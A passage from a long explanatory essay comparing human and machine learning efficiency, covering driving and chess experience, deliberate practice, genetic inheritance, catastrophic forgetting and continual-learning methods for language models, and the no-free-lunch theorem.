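The larger model had trained on far more than 100 million words. The rules don't count that training, so Qwenfant's score partly reflects experience missing from its word count. But children also learn from people who already know the language, and counting their parents' experience as their own would make almost any child look inefficient.

### Miles behind the wheel

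Many American states require teenagers to practise driving for about 50 hours with an adult. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is 1,250 miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 170.7 million miles with no human driver by December 2025 and reached 200 million in February 2026. The February total is 160,000 times the learner's distance, and it excludes the miles driven with a human supervisor in the car and the billions of miles that Waymo says its software has driven in simulation.

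This ratio compares a teenager who has barely passed a driving test with a system that has driven more safely than the average adult. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 20 years covers 240,000 miles, and Waymo's 200 million miles are about 830 times that. Even this ratio may overstate how much experience the system needed, because it could already drive without a person when it covered those miles.

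The evidence on safety is fairly strong. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues, several of whom work for Waymo, compared the rates of eleven kinds of crash over 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and injury crashes involving only one vehicle also fell significantly. An earlier study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police.

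Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Some of that advantage could have come from automatic braking and similar features in newer cars, so the researchers also compared Waymo with human drivers in recent models. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%.

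These benchmarks include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so some of the Waymo system's advantage presumably comes from constant attention rather than greater skill. The system also works only in areas that the company has prepared for it. Someone with a new licence from Phoenix can rent a car in Lisbon and drive it adequately, though not well, on the first day. The crash studies don't test this ability to drive in unfamiliar places, which may be where people's sample efficiency is most valuable.

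Very inefficient learning can still be worthwhile for a company, because every car can run a copy of the same software. Fifty hours of human practice train only one driver, and the next teenager has to start from the beginning.

### Forty-four million games of chess

AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself in roughly nine hours of training, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). Even a chess master who played or studied 20 games every day for 20 years would get through only 146,000 games. AlphaZero played about 300 times as many.

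AlphaZero also examined many positions that never occurred in those games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a later training run in which the program ran 800 simulations before each move. At that rate, a game of 80 moves, counting both sides, requires 64,000 simulations, and 44 million such games require almost three trillion. We could count these as thinking rather than experience, since a master also imagines moves that nobody plays, but no master has imagined nearly that many.

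All this practice made the network good at choosing which moves to examine. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish while evaluating about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million or so. AlphaZero became much stronger than any human player, but it needed far more practice games than a person does and examined far more positions in each game.

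A program can learn from less experience if its designers supply more knowledge. FUSc#, a chess program from 2008 whose programmers had chosen which features of a position it should consider, improved considerably after only 119 training games. But its rating peaked at about 2000, the level of a strong club player. AlphaZero had to discover for itself that an exposed king is dangerous, while a human beginner can read this early in an introductory book.

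### What a person brings to the first lesson

Someone who starts driving lessons at 16 has been awake for about $16 \times 365 \times 14 \approx 82{,}000$ hours. In that time she has learned that a parked lorry can hide a child, that a ball rolling into the road may have someone running after it, and that a person looking at a phone hasn't seen her. Her 50 hours of driving practice are less than a thousandth of her waking hours, and they mainly teach her to apply this knowledge to pedals, mirrors and road signs.

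Some of what she brings was present at birth or developed with little practice. *A critique of pure learning* argues that animals function so well so soon after birth mainly because of innate mechanisms, not a better learning algorithm that engineers have yet to find. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little language to work out its grammar without inborn constraints on which grammars they consider. Some researchers have treated language models as a refutation, since the models learn grammar without such constraints. Bazin and colleagues reply that models trained on realistic amounts of text don't yet match people, so they haven't shown that a child could learn grammar without the constraints. The models' failure doesn't show that Chomsky was right either, because a different general learning method might succeed.

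Teaching also greatly reduces the experience a learner needs. An instructor can say "look over your shoulder before changing lanes" in three seconds, while a learner relying on trial and error might need several near misses or a collision to find the rule. Teaching works this well only if the learner already understands the sentence and can connect it to the road.

The instructor didn't discover the rule either. Road signs, traffic laws and the layout of junctions record what earlier generations learned from crashes, and a chess opening in a book may condense thousands of games by people the reader never met. The 146,000 games in the comparison with AlphaZero therefore understate how much chess a master has learned from. Nearly all the text used to train language models was written by people, so they inherit culture too, and far more of it than a person does. AlphaZero, unusually, learned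 from no human games.

### How experts differ from beginners

William Chase and Herbert Simon published the best-known experiment on chess expertise in 1973. They showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds and asked each to rebuild it from memory. The master placed about 16 of roughly 25 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the experimenters placed the pieces at random instead, the master's advantage disappeared.

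The master evidently didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon concluded that he saw familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and could remember each group as a single item. If so, experts would need to know tens of thousands of these groups. The study tested only three players, and later experiments found that masters keep a small advantage with random positions, perhaps because some familiar groups occur by chance. But their large advantage with real positions has held up.

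If expertise consists largely of learned patterns, people who practise more should generally be better. The psychologist Anders Ericsson and colleagues reported in 1993 that the better violinists at a music academy had accumulated more deliberate practice. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) describes this as solitary practice between lessons, with goals and methods that a teacher helps the student choose, as opposed to merely playing a lot.

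Critics accept that practice helps, but argue that it explains much less of the difference between people than Ericsson claimed. They square the correlation between practice and performance to get the share of the variation in performance that practice statistically accounts for. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* discusses a study of 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club, in which the correlation was 0.42, so practice accounted for $0.42^2 \approx 18\%$ of the variation in ratings. *Facing facts about deliberate practice* (Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues, 2014) puts the share at about a third in both chess and music after allowing for measurement error. For music alone, *The influence of deliberate practice on musical achievement* (Platz, Kopiez and colleagues, 2014) combined 13 studies of 788 people and found a correlation of 0.61, or 37% of the variation.

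Much of the dispute concerns what counts as practice. An influential analysis by Macnamara and colleagues found that deliberate practice explained only 14% of the variance in performance. Ericsson and Harwell objected that it had used a different definition of deliberate practice. *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* reports that they got more than 50% after keeping only the studies that met stricter criteria and correcting for measurement error. But the original violin study seems to have found an unusually large effect. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* puts that study's correlation between practice and performance at 0.70, compared with an average of 0.48 in later music studies.

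These percentages don't measure how much practice a skill requires. If every player in a club had practised for exactly 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences in their skill, even if none of them could have become good without it. The unexplained part suggests that some people get more out of the same hours than others. Human sample efficiency is therefore a range, and a machine could learn more efficiently than some people but not others.

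### Why learning chess doesn't teach driving

The experiment with random positions suggests that a chess master's skill won't help much elsewhere, and most research on transfer supports this. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed experiments in which people trained in chess, music or memory exercises and then took tests of unrelated abilities, such as mathematics or general reasoning. Some found small benefits, but these shrank towards zero when the comparison group also did something new and engaging, which suggests that excitement or expectations produced much of the effect. Skills transfer better when they share components, as when a cyclist who learns to drive already knows how to judge the speed of oncoming traffic.

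The transfer experiments don't rule out the claim that a learner driver benefits from 16 years of earlier experience, because everyone in both groups can already see, talk, count and follow instructions. The experiments measure only what a few months of chess add to this earlier learning. To measure the value of the earlier learning itself, researchers would have to compare ordinary learners with people who had grown up without it.

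So an adult who picks up a new skill quickly is probably reusing abilities that nearly all adults have, together with parts of specific skills that happen to fit. Her speed probably doesn't come from a general ability to learn that years of work have strengthened.

### Should evolution count as training?

If a teenager's 82,000 waking hours count as preparation, perhaps her ancestors' lives should count too. Moravec credited natural selection with making seeing and moving easy for people, and *A critique of pure learning* applies the same idea to the wiring of nervous systems in general, which selection has shaped over quadrillions of animals. On this view, a baby is closer to a trained model than to a network with random weights, and people learn quickly because most of the learning already happened during evolution. A language model's training on trillions of words would then correspond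 to evolution, and only what it learns after its release would correspond to a human childhood.

The usual reply is that very little of that learning could fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possibilities, so it holds at most

$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits},$$

or about as much as an old compact disc. *Lost in translation* compares this with an estimate of $10^{14}$ bits for the brain, which allows only one bit for each connection between neurons. Even if the whole genome did nothing but list connections, it would be too small by a factor of about 17,000. A worm is different. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and naming the two neurons at the ends of every connection takes only about 115,000 bits, so its genome can specify the whole circuit.

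The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because a genome doesn't have to list connections one by one. An instruction to connect each cell to its nearest neighbours is short, however many cells there are. *Constructive connectomics* makes this objection about the mouse brain, where a full table of connections would take about 10 terabytes. Most conceivable tables describe brains that could never grow, and a growing brain follows regular rules that need much less information. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, study the same idea by using a compact "genome" to generate the weights of a much larger artificial network. Such a network can have complex abilities before it has any experience of its own.

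The genome is therefore too small to hold a connection-by-connection record of a trained brain, but other kinds of inheritance remain possible. A list of English words, or of the tens of thousands of patterns a chess master knows, would fit easily because it would need only millions of bits. But evolution could not have stored either list, since no distant ancestor spoke English or played chess. The genome could well hold instructions for a visual system that finds objects, a tendency to watch faces, and a good learning rule. Evolution seems to have supplied much of what lets people learn to drive with 50 hours of lessons, but not experience of driving.

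Counting evolution consistently would also raise the machines' total. Engineers have spent decades selecting network designs by discarding the ones that learned badly, and language models train on text written by people whose brains evolved. A more direct test could build on BabyLM. Researchers could use many simulated lifetimes to select a set of starting instructions that contains no English and is small enough to fit in a genome. They could then train the resulting network on 100 million words. If it reached the adults' score on BLiMP and did well on the rarer constructions, a better starting point would be enough to explain much of the child's advantage. If it did no better than GPT-BERT, the explanation would more likely lie in something the word count leaves out, such as seeing, acting and talking with other people.

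## Why a trained network has trouble learning more

Better starting instructions might help a network learn its first skill from less experience, but wouldn't necessarily protect that skill from catastrophic forgetting when the network trains on a second one. Even a network with a single weight can show how this happens.

### Forgetting with one weight

Suppose a courier company predicts delivery times by multiplying the distance $x$, in kilometres, by a weight $w$. In town, one kilometre takes three minutes, so training on town deliveries brings the weight to 3. The company then opens a motorway route, where two kilometres take two minutes, and trains the model only on motorway trips. Each training step moves the weight in the direction that reduces the squared error on the latest trip,

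$$w \leftarrow w - 0.1 \times 2x(wx - y),$$

where $y$ is the true time and 0.1 is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With $w = 3$, the model predicts six minutes for the motorway trip, four too many, so the first step lowers the weight by $0.1 \times 2 \times 2 \times 4 = 1.6$.

| Training on the motorway | Weight | Squared error, motorway | Squared error, town |
|---|---|---|---|
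| Before | 3.00 | 16.00 | 0.00 |
| After 1 step | 1.40 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| After 2 steps | 1.08 | 0.03 | 3.69 |
| After many steps | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

Nothing has malfunctioned. Training reduces the error on the data it receives, and that data no longer includes town trips.

One weight can't fit both roads, so some forgetting was unavoidable here. But suppose the company adds a second weight $v$ that counts only on the motorway. The model now predicts $wx$ in town and $(w+v)x$ on the motorway, so $w = 3$ and $v = -2$ would fit both roads perfectly. Both weights contribute equally to the motorway error, though, so training on motorway trips lowers both by the same amount and stops at $w = 2$ and $v = -1$. The model now predicts two minutes for a kilometre in town instead of three. It forgot part of what it had learned, even though it could have fit both roads, because the motorway trips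 contained nothing to keep $w$ at 3.

A language model has billions of weights, and many of them affect a wide range of tasks. Grammar learned from novels therefore also helps with contracts, but training on new tasks can damage old skills. Developers largely avoid this problem in the original training by shuffling the data, so that novels and contracts keep alternating. A model learning on the job gets its experience in order, and last year's tasks may not come up again for months.

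### An arithmetic lesson in 1989

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the best-known early demonstration of the problem in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit addition problems that include a 1, such as 1 + 6, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 that include a 2. After one round of the new problems, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. It even got worse for a while at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

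A second experiment tested a network on a memory task that people had done in a 1959 study. The learner memorises a list of word pairs, then a second list that gives the first word of each pair a new partner. People who had learned the second list well could still recall about half of the first, but the network lost practically all of it. So people also suffer from this kind of interference, but much less than the network did.

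Large language models also forget, though usually less completely. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists studies in which further training on new instructions damaged a model's reasoning, reading comprehension and knowledge of particular fields.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also get worse at learning new things, whether or not it forgets old ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which required telling two kinds of object apart in photographs. They tested it on each task right after training on it, so forgetting could not lower the score. With one choice of training settings, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a far simpler linear model.

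A trained network has trouble learning more partly because some of its units stop responding. A typical unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If training lowers the constant so far that the total is negative for every example the network sees, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the network's error, so training doesn't adjust them and the unit keeps outputting zero.

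Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a tiny share of the least useful units. It measures the usefulness of unit $i$ by a running average of

$$|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|,$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's output and the $w_{ik}$ are the weights that carry it onwards. A reset unit gets new random incoming weights, while its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network currently does. The method also protects it from another reset until it has had time to become useful. With these resets, accuracy stayed high over 5,000 tasks.

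The experiment tested a remedy for lost plasticity, not for forgetting. Resetting units could make forgetting worse, because a unit that an old skill needs may contribute little to the current task and so be reset. It's also unclear how much loss of plasticity affects large language models. The experiments on them described below involve only a few skills in a row, too few to reveal a decline that takes hundreds of tasks to appear.

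### Fast and slow memory in the brain

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed an explanation of how people avoid catastrophic forgetting. They took a network that had already learned facts about animals and plants and taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims but can't fly. When they trained it only on the penguin, it learned quickly but lost some of what it had learned about other animals. When they mixed the penguin in with the older examples, it learned much more slowly but forgot little.

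They suggested that the brain combines the advantages of both. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, records an experience quickly. It then replays the experience many times to the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, which changes a little each time so it can fit new knowledge in with the old. Much of this seems to happen during sleep. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) write in *Language Models Need Sleep* that the sleeping brain extracts general patterns from the day's events rather than just copying them.

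Damage to the hippocampus can leave people unable to form new memories of events while they keep many older ones, which supports the proposal. Behrouz and colleagues compare a language model to such a patient because nothing moves from its context into its weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI publication Transformer, makes a similar comparison to the film *Memento*, whose main character can't form new memories and relies on notes and tattoos.

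The division isn't absolute. Henry Molaison, a patient who had lost most of his hippocampus, got better from day to day at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. Some skills evidently reach long-term memory by another route. The theory is therefore better at explaining how a bookkeeper remembers yesterday's meeting than how she learns to notice a wrong total at a glance.

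### Mixing old examples with new ones

Engineers can imitate the brain's replay by mixing old data into the new training. If the courier company adds town trips to the motorway trips, training will bring the weights to 3 and −2, where both errors are zero. The safest version is to retrain on all the data each time, but the computation grows quickly. A company that did this after each of 100 equal batches would process 5,050 batches in total instead of 100.

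Mixing a sample of the old data into the new training text is often enough to limit forgetting. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model kept a substantial amount of its earlier knowledge when only 10% of the training text was old. That makes each update about 11% longer. But all the earlier jobs have to share that 10%, so after 100 jobs each would get only about 0.1% of the text.

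Two recent papers try to use the sample better. *When to Review* (2026) schedules each old example separately, as a flashcard program does, because a random sample wastes training on examples the model still gets right. The method in *Replay on Demand* (2026) adds old text when the model's error on it rises above the original level. A model trained this way forgot substantially less than one trained without replay, but the method can respond only to forgetting that shows up in the old text it checks.

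Sometimes the old data isn't available at all, because it is private or the original developer never released it. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that a model can write its own replacement. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and let it generate text. During training, they penalised the model for changing its predictions on that text:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}).$$

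Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

One experiment taught Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion weights. Given only the marker that starts a text, the model produced passages such as a summary of a medical trial and an introduction to Cinderella. Penalising changes in its predictions on such passages during the Verilog training kept its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge almost unchanged. Adding ordinary training on another developer's text caused more forgetting than training on Verilog alone, perhaps because the model then had to learn that text too.

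Replay can't help much if a model has no room left to learn. Marek and colleagues trained two models with six million weights each, mostly on English, and then taught them Spanish. The model first trained on 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish without getting worse at English, but the one first trained on 17,000 tokens per weight got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish. Companies often train small models on very large amounts of text because small models are cheaper to run, so these models may have little room left to learn a job.

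### Protecting old weights and adding new ones

Another approach is to leave the weights that matter most for old skills nearly fixed. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* names elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind published in 2017, as one of the best-known methods. It trains on

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is the old value of weight $i$ and $F_i$ estimates how strongly the old task's results depend on it. In the courier model, $v$ never affected the town predictions, so its importance is zero. The penalty therefore applies only to $w$, and training settles on $w = 3$ and $v = -2$ without seeing another town trip.

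Elastic weight consolidation requires two extra numbers per weight, or about 32 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes per number. The larger problem is that more weights become important with every job, until the network has few left that it can change freely. Behrouz and colleagues compared elastic weight consolidation with their own method on Llama models of about 3 and 8 billion weights. The models had to learn new categories of text, such as kinds of customer question, in stages. The team's own method was more accurate on all three datasets, though they may have put less effort into tuning elastic weight consolidation.

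Another option is to freeze the old weights and add new ones. The popular version is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a frozen table of weights $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are much thinner tables. If $W$ is a square table with 4,096 rows, and $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, then $B$ and $A$ together have 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Removing $BA$ restores the old model exactly.

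But while the addition is in use, it changes the model's answers to everything, including old questions. Studies also disagree about whether LoRA reduces forgetting. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which LoRA forgot less than ordinary training, whereas Marek and colleagues found that it learned less about mathematics and forgot more. However, they used the same very low learning rate for every method, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage because it usually works best with a higher one.

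Keeping a separate set of additions for each job prevents the jobs from interfering with each other. But someone has to decide which set to use, as the engineers did for the household robots, and a lesson from one job won't help with the next. Transformer compares these additions to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for small changes but can't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

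### A model as its own teacher

Ordinary training on examples pushes a model to reproduce someone else's answers word for word, which can shift its behaviour much more than the new skill requires. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the model's in-context learning to avoid this. The same model plays two roles. As the teacher, it sees a question $x$ together with an expert's answer $c$. As the student, it sees only the question and writes its own answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

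$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big).$$

This works only if the teacher is good and doesn't differ too much from the student. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% with an expert's example in its context. The example also changed the model's behaviour only about half as much as ordinary training on the examples did (a divergence from the original model of 0.68, against 1.26).

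The team then taught one model three skills in sequence: science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. With self-distillation, the model kept the earlier skills while learning the later ones, but with ordinary training on examples it lost each skill when it started learning the next. They also taught the model about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after its original training. The last column of the table covers questions that use the new facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid.

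| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long as ordinary training on examples. It also depends on the model being good at in-context learning. On the science questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary training, while one with 14 billion did seven points better. Models trained this way still lost some of their earlier abilities.

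A similar method did badly in a longer test. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. They used self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which the teacher sees feedback on the model's attempts. The model's score on hard mathematics problems rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first stage, but fell back to 34.4% by the end. Its tool-use score ended at 9.9%, compared with 48.9% before this training. A version whose teacher changed faster scored almost zero after the third stage. GRPO, an older form of reinforcement learning that makes the better answers in a group more probable, improved the model less at first but left it better than the original in every category.

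*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, had reported that the method balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO. But it tested training on only one coding task, and Wang and colleagues found that the damage builds up over several tasks. Their explanation is that self-distillation corrects every word of an answer, so the model also repeatedly copies any bad habits of the teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues saw a mild case of this when their model began answers with "Based on the text..." although it had been given no text.

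The failure in Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't refute the success with three skills, because the teachers in the two experiments received different information. *iSDFT* (2026) notes that several recent studies have found conditions under which self-distillation harms reasoning or abilities the model already had. A developer would want to see self-distillation work on a much longer series of tasks before relying on it for a job that lasts years.

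### Changing while reading, and sleeping

The methods above train a model in separate sessions, but a model can also change some of its weights while it is working. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) presents one that does this. According to Transformer, a small memory module adjusts itself whenever something surprising happens, while the much larger main model stays frozen. A related approach in *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) led to a model called Hope, in which some parts change quickly and others slowly. Transformer reports that Hope has between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, and quotes Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, as saying that the approach probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less".

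If a model changes separately for every user, its developer has to store and test many versions. IBM's Gabe Goodhart adds that people trust AI systems partly because fixed weights make them behave the same way from day to day.

Google's "sleep" method goes further by moving what the fast parts have learned into the slow ones. An early version of Behrouz and colleagues' paper on the method appeared in September 2025, and the paper itself in June 2026. Google's post about it followed on 27 October 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*.

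While awake, the model reads text and stores new information in parts that change often. Before it overwrites one of these parts, it stops reading and activates a small set of unused weights in a slower part. The teacher is the model before the overwriting, and the student is the model after it, with these weights added. Training changes only these weights until the student behaves like the teacher on text the model generates. The model can then clear its temporary memory.

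In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes its own practice texts. These relate to what it has just learned but, by design, also bring in unrelated knowledge. The model trains on the texts expected to improve it most and learns to write more texts like the ones that helped.

In one test, a model read 200 short passages and then answered questions about them without seeing them again. It answered 31.9% correctly before reading the passages and 32.0% after ordinary training on them. Sleep raised the score to 46.2%, but only to 36.2% without dreaming, so most of the gain came from practising on material the model had written itself, much as students remember more after explaining a chapter than after rereading it. The previous best method, SEAL, also uses self-written material and reached 43.2%.

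In another test, models had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages absent from their original training. A model that relied on its context lost most of what it had learned, while a version with three stages of consolidation did almost as well as when it learned each language separately.

In a puzzle test with a model of about 1 billion weights, sleep succeeded 80% of the time and SEAL 72.5%. Ordinary test-time training, which briefly adjusts the weights for each puzzle, succeeded 10% of the time. The test used only eight puzzles, chosen from those a model of this kind could solve, so sleep's lead over SEAL may be only a few attempts.

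As Search Engine Journal points out, Google hasn't reported how much computation a night's sleep requires, and nobody outside the team has reproduced the results. The largest models had about 8 billion weights. Each consolidation uses up some reserve weights in the slower parts, so a model used for years might run out of them unless some could be freed.

### Is this the bottleneck?

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in an essay that the lack of continual learning is a "huge huge problem" for language models, and that developers won't solve it within a few years. He imagined teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after her first mistake and giving the next student, who has never played, notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. He thought people are valuable at work largely because they learn from their own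 failures and make many small improvements.

Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with Patel. That August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

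By the end of November 2026, the published evidence didn't support Douglas. The best agent in the Continual Learning Exam failed more than half of its levels, and the weight-changing methods described above had worked on only a few skills in a row, on models far smaller than the leading ones. Cursor's frequent updates to its coding model show that a company can keep training a product in use, but not that the model accumulates skills for years. Douglas never defined "satisfying", though, and laboratories may have better unpublished methods.

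Others doubt that the weights need to change at all. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects ever larger systems to become indistinguishable from people in how they learn, without a special solution. The test with the 2025 disasters gives this view some support, because a model with the right article in its context did at least as well as one trained on the facts. But the model was given the right article every time, which no search system can guarantee, and looking up facts isn't enough to learn a skill such as playing the saxophone.

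Anthropic's most recent work on the problem improves the notes that models keep. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports on research from 6 November in which Claude models played the video game Pokémon Red and kept notes in files. In about 10,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 files with nearly a million characters and won one badge. It once spent 17 steps only creating and deleting files. Fable 5 wrote ten files with about 43,000 characters and won four badges. It recorded strategies and rules it had worked out, and left out what it could read off the screen at any time. Fable 5 is also a better model, so we can't tell how much its notes contributed.

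A second experiment isolates the effect of the notes better. Claude's notes placed a building on the east side of a mountain, but it was on the west side. Each time Claude left the building, it thought it had already crossed the mountain, and it fell off the same ledge three times. Anthropic then had Claude review its notes between sessions, a process Anthropic also calls dreaming. Claude compared the notes with the exact record of the game and corrected the mistake. It then crossed the mountain and reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps. This is a single example, and the lesson was a fact that fits in a sentence, but it shows that an agent with fixed weights can correct a false belief.

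Some people also think that other weaknesses matter more, or that AI can change the world without fixing this one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that language models would have a transformational impact even if they never learned continually. Liu worries that avoiding forgetting is only part of the problem. People still choose and prepare the training data, he says, while a person on the job has to work out what the problem is and which experiences are worth learning from. The earlier cases also include other kinds of failure, such as an agent that can't see that its 3D model is misshapen and so can't learn from the mistake.

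Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab, reject the usual approach and want agents that learn constantly from their own experience rather than from human text, they say in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They think the world is too complex for any agent to learn in advance. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 photograph experiment doesn't show this, because it didn't include a retest on the earlier tasks.

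### Observations that would decide

The most useful experiment would give copies of one leading model the same job for perhaps 1,000 assignments, enough that the full history no longer fits in the context. One copy could keep notes, another could update its weights, a third could do both, and a fourth would start each assignment fresh. At the end, all four would do new versions of some of the earliest assignments. If the copy that only kept notes improved as fast as the copies that updated their weights, Lambert would be right that nothing more is needed. If it levelled off while those copies kept improving and retained their early skills, that would support Patel.

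If all the copies did badly, they might lack experience or something else. To find out, researchers could give a fresh copy the best handover notes an experienced employee can write. If it then worked as well as she does, it had lacked only experience that notes can convey. If it still failed, researchers could train its weights on a long record of her work. If that worked, it would suggest that some of what she knows can't be written down, as Patel's saxophone example implies. If the copy failed even then, that would point to a weakness such as poor vision or judgement, which no method of remembering would repair.

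Sutton's claim about forgetting needs a different test. Researchers could train an agent with continual backpropagation on a few hundred tasks, then give it the first ones again without warning. They would record how well it did before any new practice and how quickly it recovered. They could also give a pretrained language model the same tasks and the same amount of new experience. If the agent that had learned only from its own experience eventually caught up with the language model and kept its old skills, human text would look much less necessary than most developers assume.

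## Whether one simple algorithm could be enough

An agent needs a learning rule that turns experience into better behaviour, whether it keeps its lessons in notes or in weights. AlphaZero's learning rule can be described in a paragraph, but AlphaZero has mastered only board games. An equally short rule that could learn anything people learn would be a much bigger discovery. Several mathematical results appear to show that nobody will find one, but how much they rule out depends on their assumptions.

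### An average over all possible worlds

David Wolpert proved the best known of these results, the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1996. Suppose a learner is told whether some kinds of mushroom are safe or poisonous and has to predict the rest. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) explains that every learner gets exactly 50% of the unseen cases right, averaged over all possible ways of assigning the answers.

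For example, suppose there are four kinds of mushroom. A learner knows that A and B are safe and has to predict whether C and D are.

| C | D | Correct if it predicts "both safe" | Correct if it predicts "both poisonous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 2 | 0 |
| Safe | Poisonous | 1 | 1 |
| Poisonous | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | 0 | 2 |

Both strategies get an average of one out of two right, and so does any other strategy. The count leaves out A and B because a learner could get those right just by repeating what it was told. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) defends leaving them out.

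The theorem gives every possible world equal weight, which *Computational reach of machine learning models is independent of untrained quantum resources* (2023) identifies as the central premise of such results. Nearly all of those worlds have no pattern to learn. With 100 kinds of mushroom, there are $2^{100}$ ways to label each one safe or unsafe to eat, but fewer than $2^{80}$ programs are shorter than 80 bits, so fewer than one labeling in a million has a description that short. In real forests, mushrooms that look and smell alike are often equally safe to eat. A learner that prefers simple explanations will do well in a world where they are usually right.

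Another version of the theorem doesn't rely on averages. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves that for any learner, there is some rule that it has at least a 10% chance of learning with an error of 10% or more. But that rule may be one that nobody ever needs to learn.

Neither version favours complicated learners, since one with a thousand specialised mechanisms would also average 50% over all possible worlds. The theorem shows that a learner needs some inductive bias, which is a preference among explanations that fit the data equally well. It leaves open whether a short program could contain a bias good enough for our world.

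### A sequence that always does the opposite

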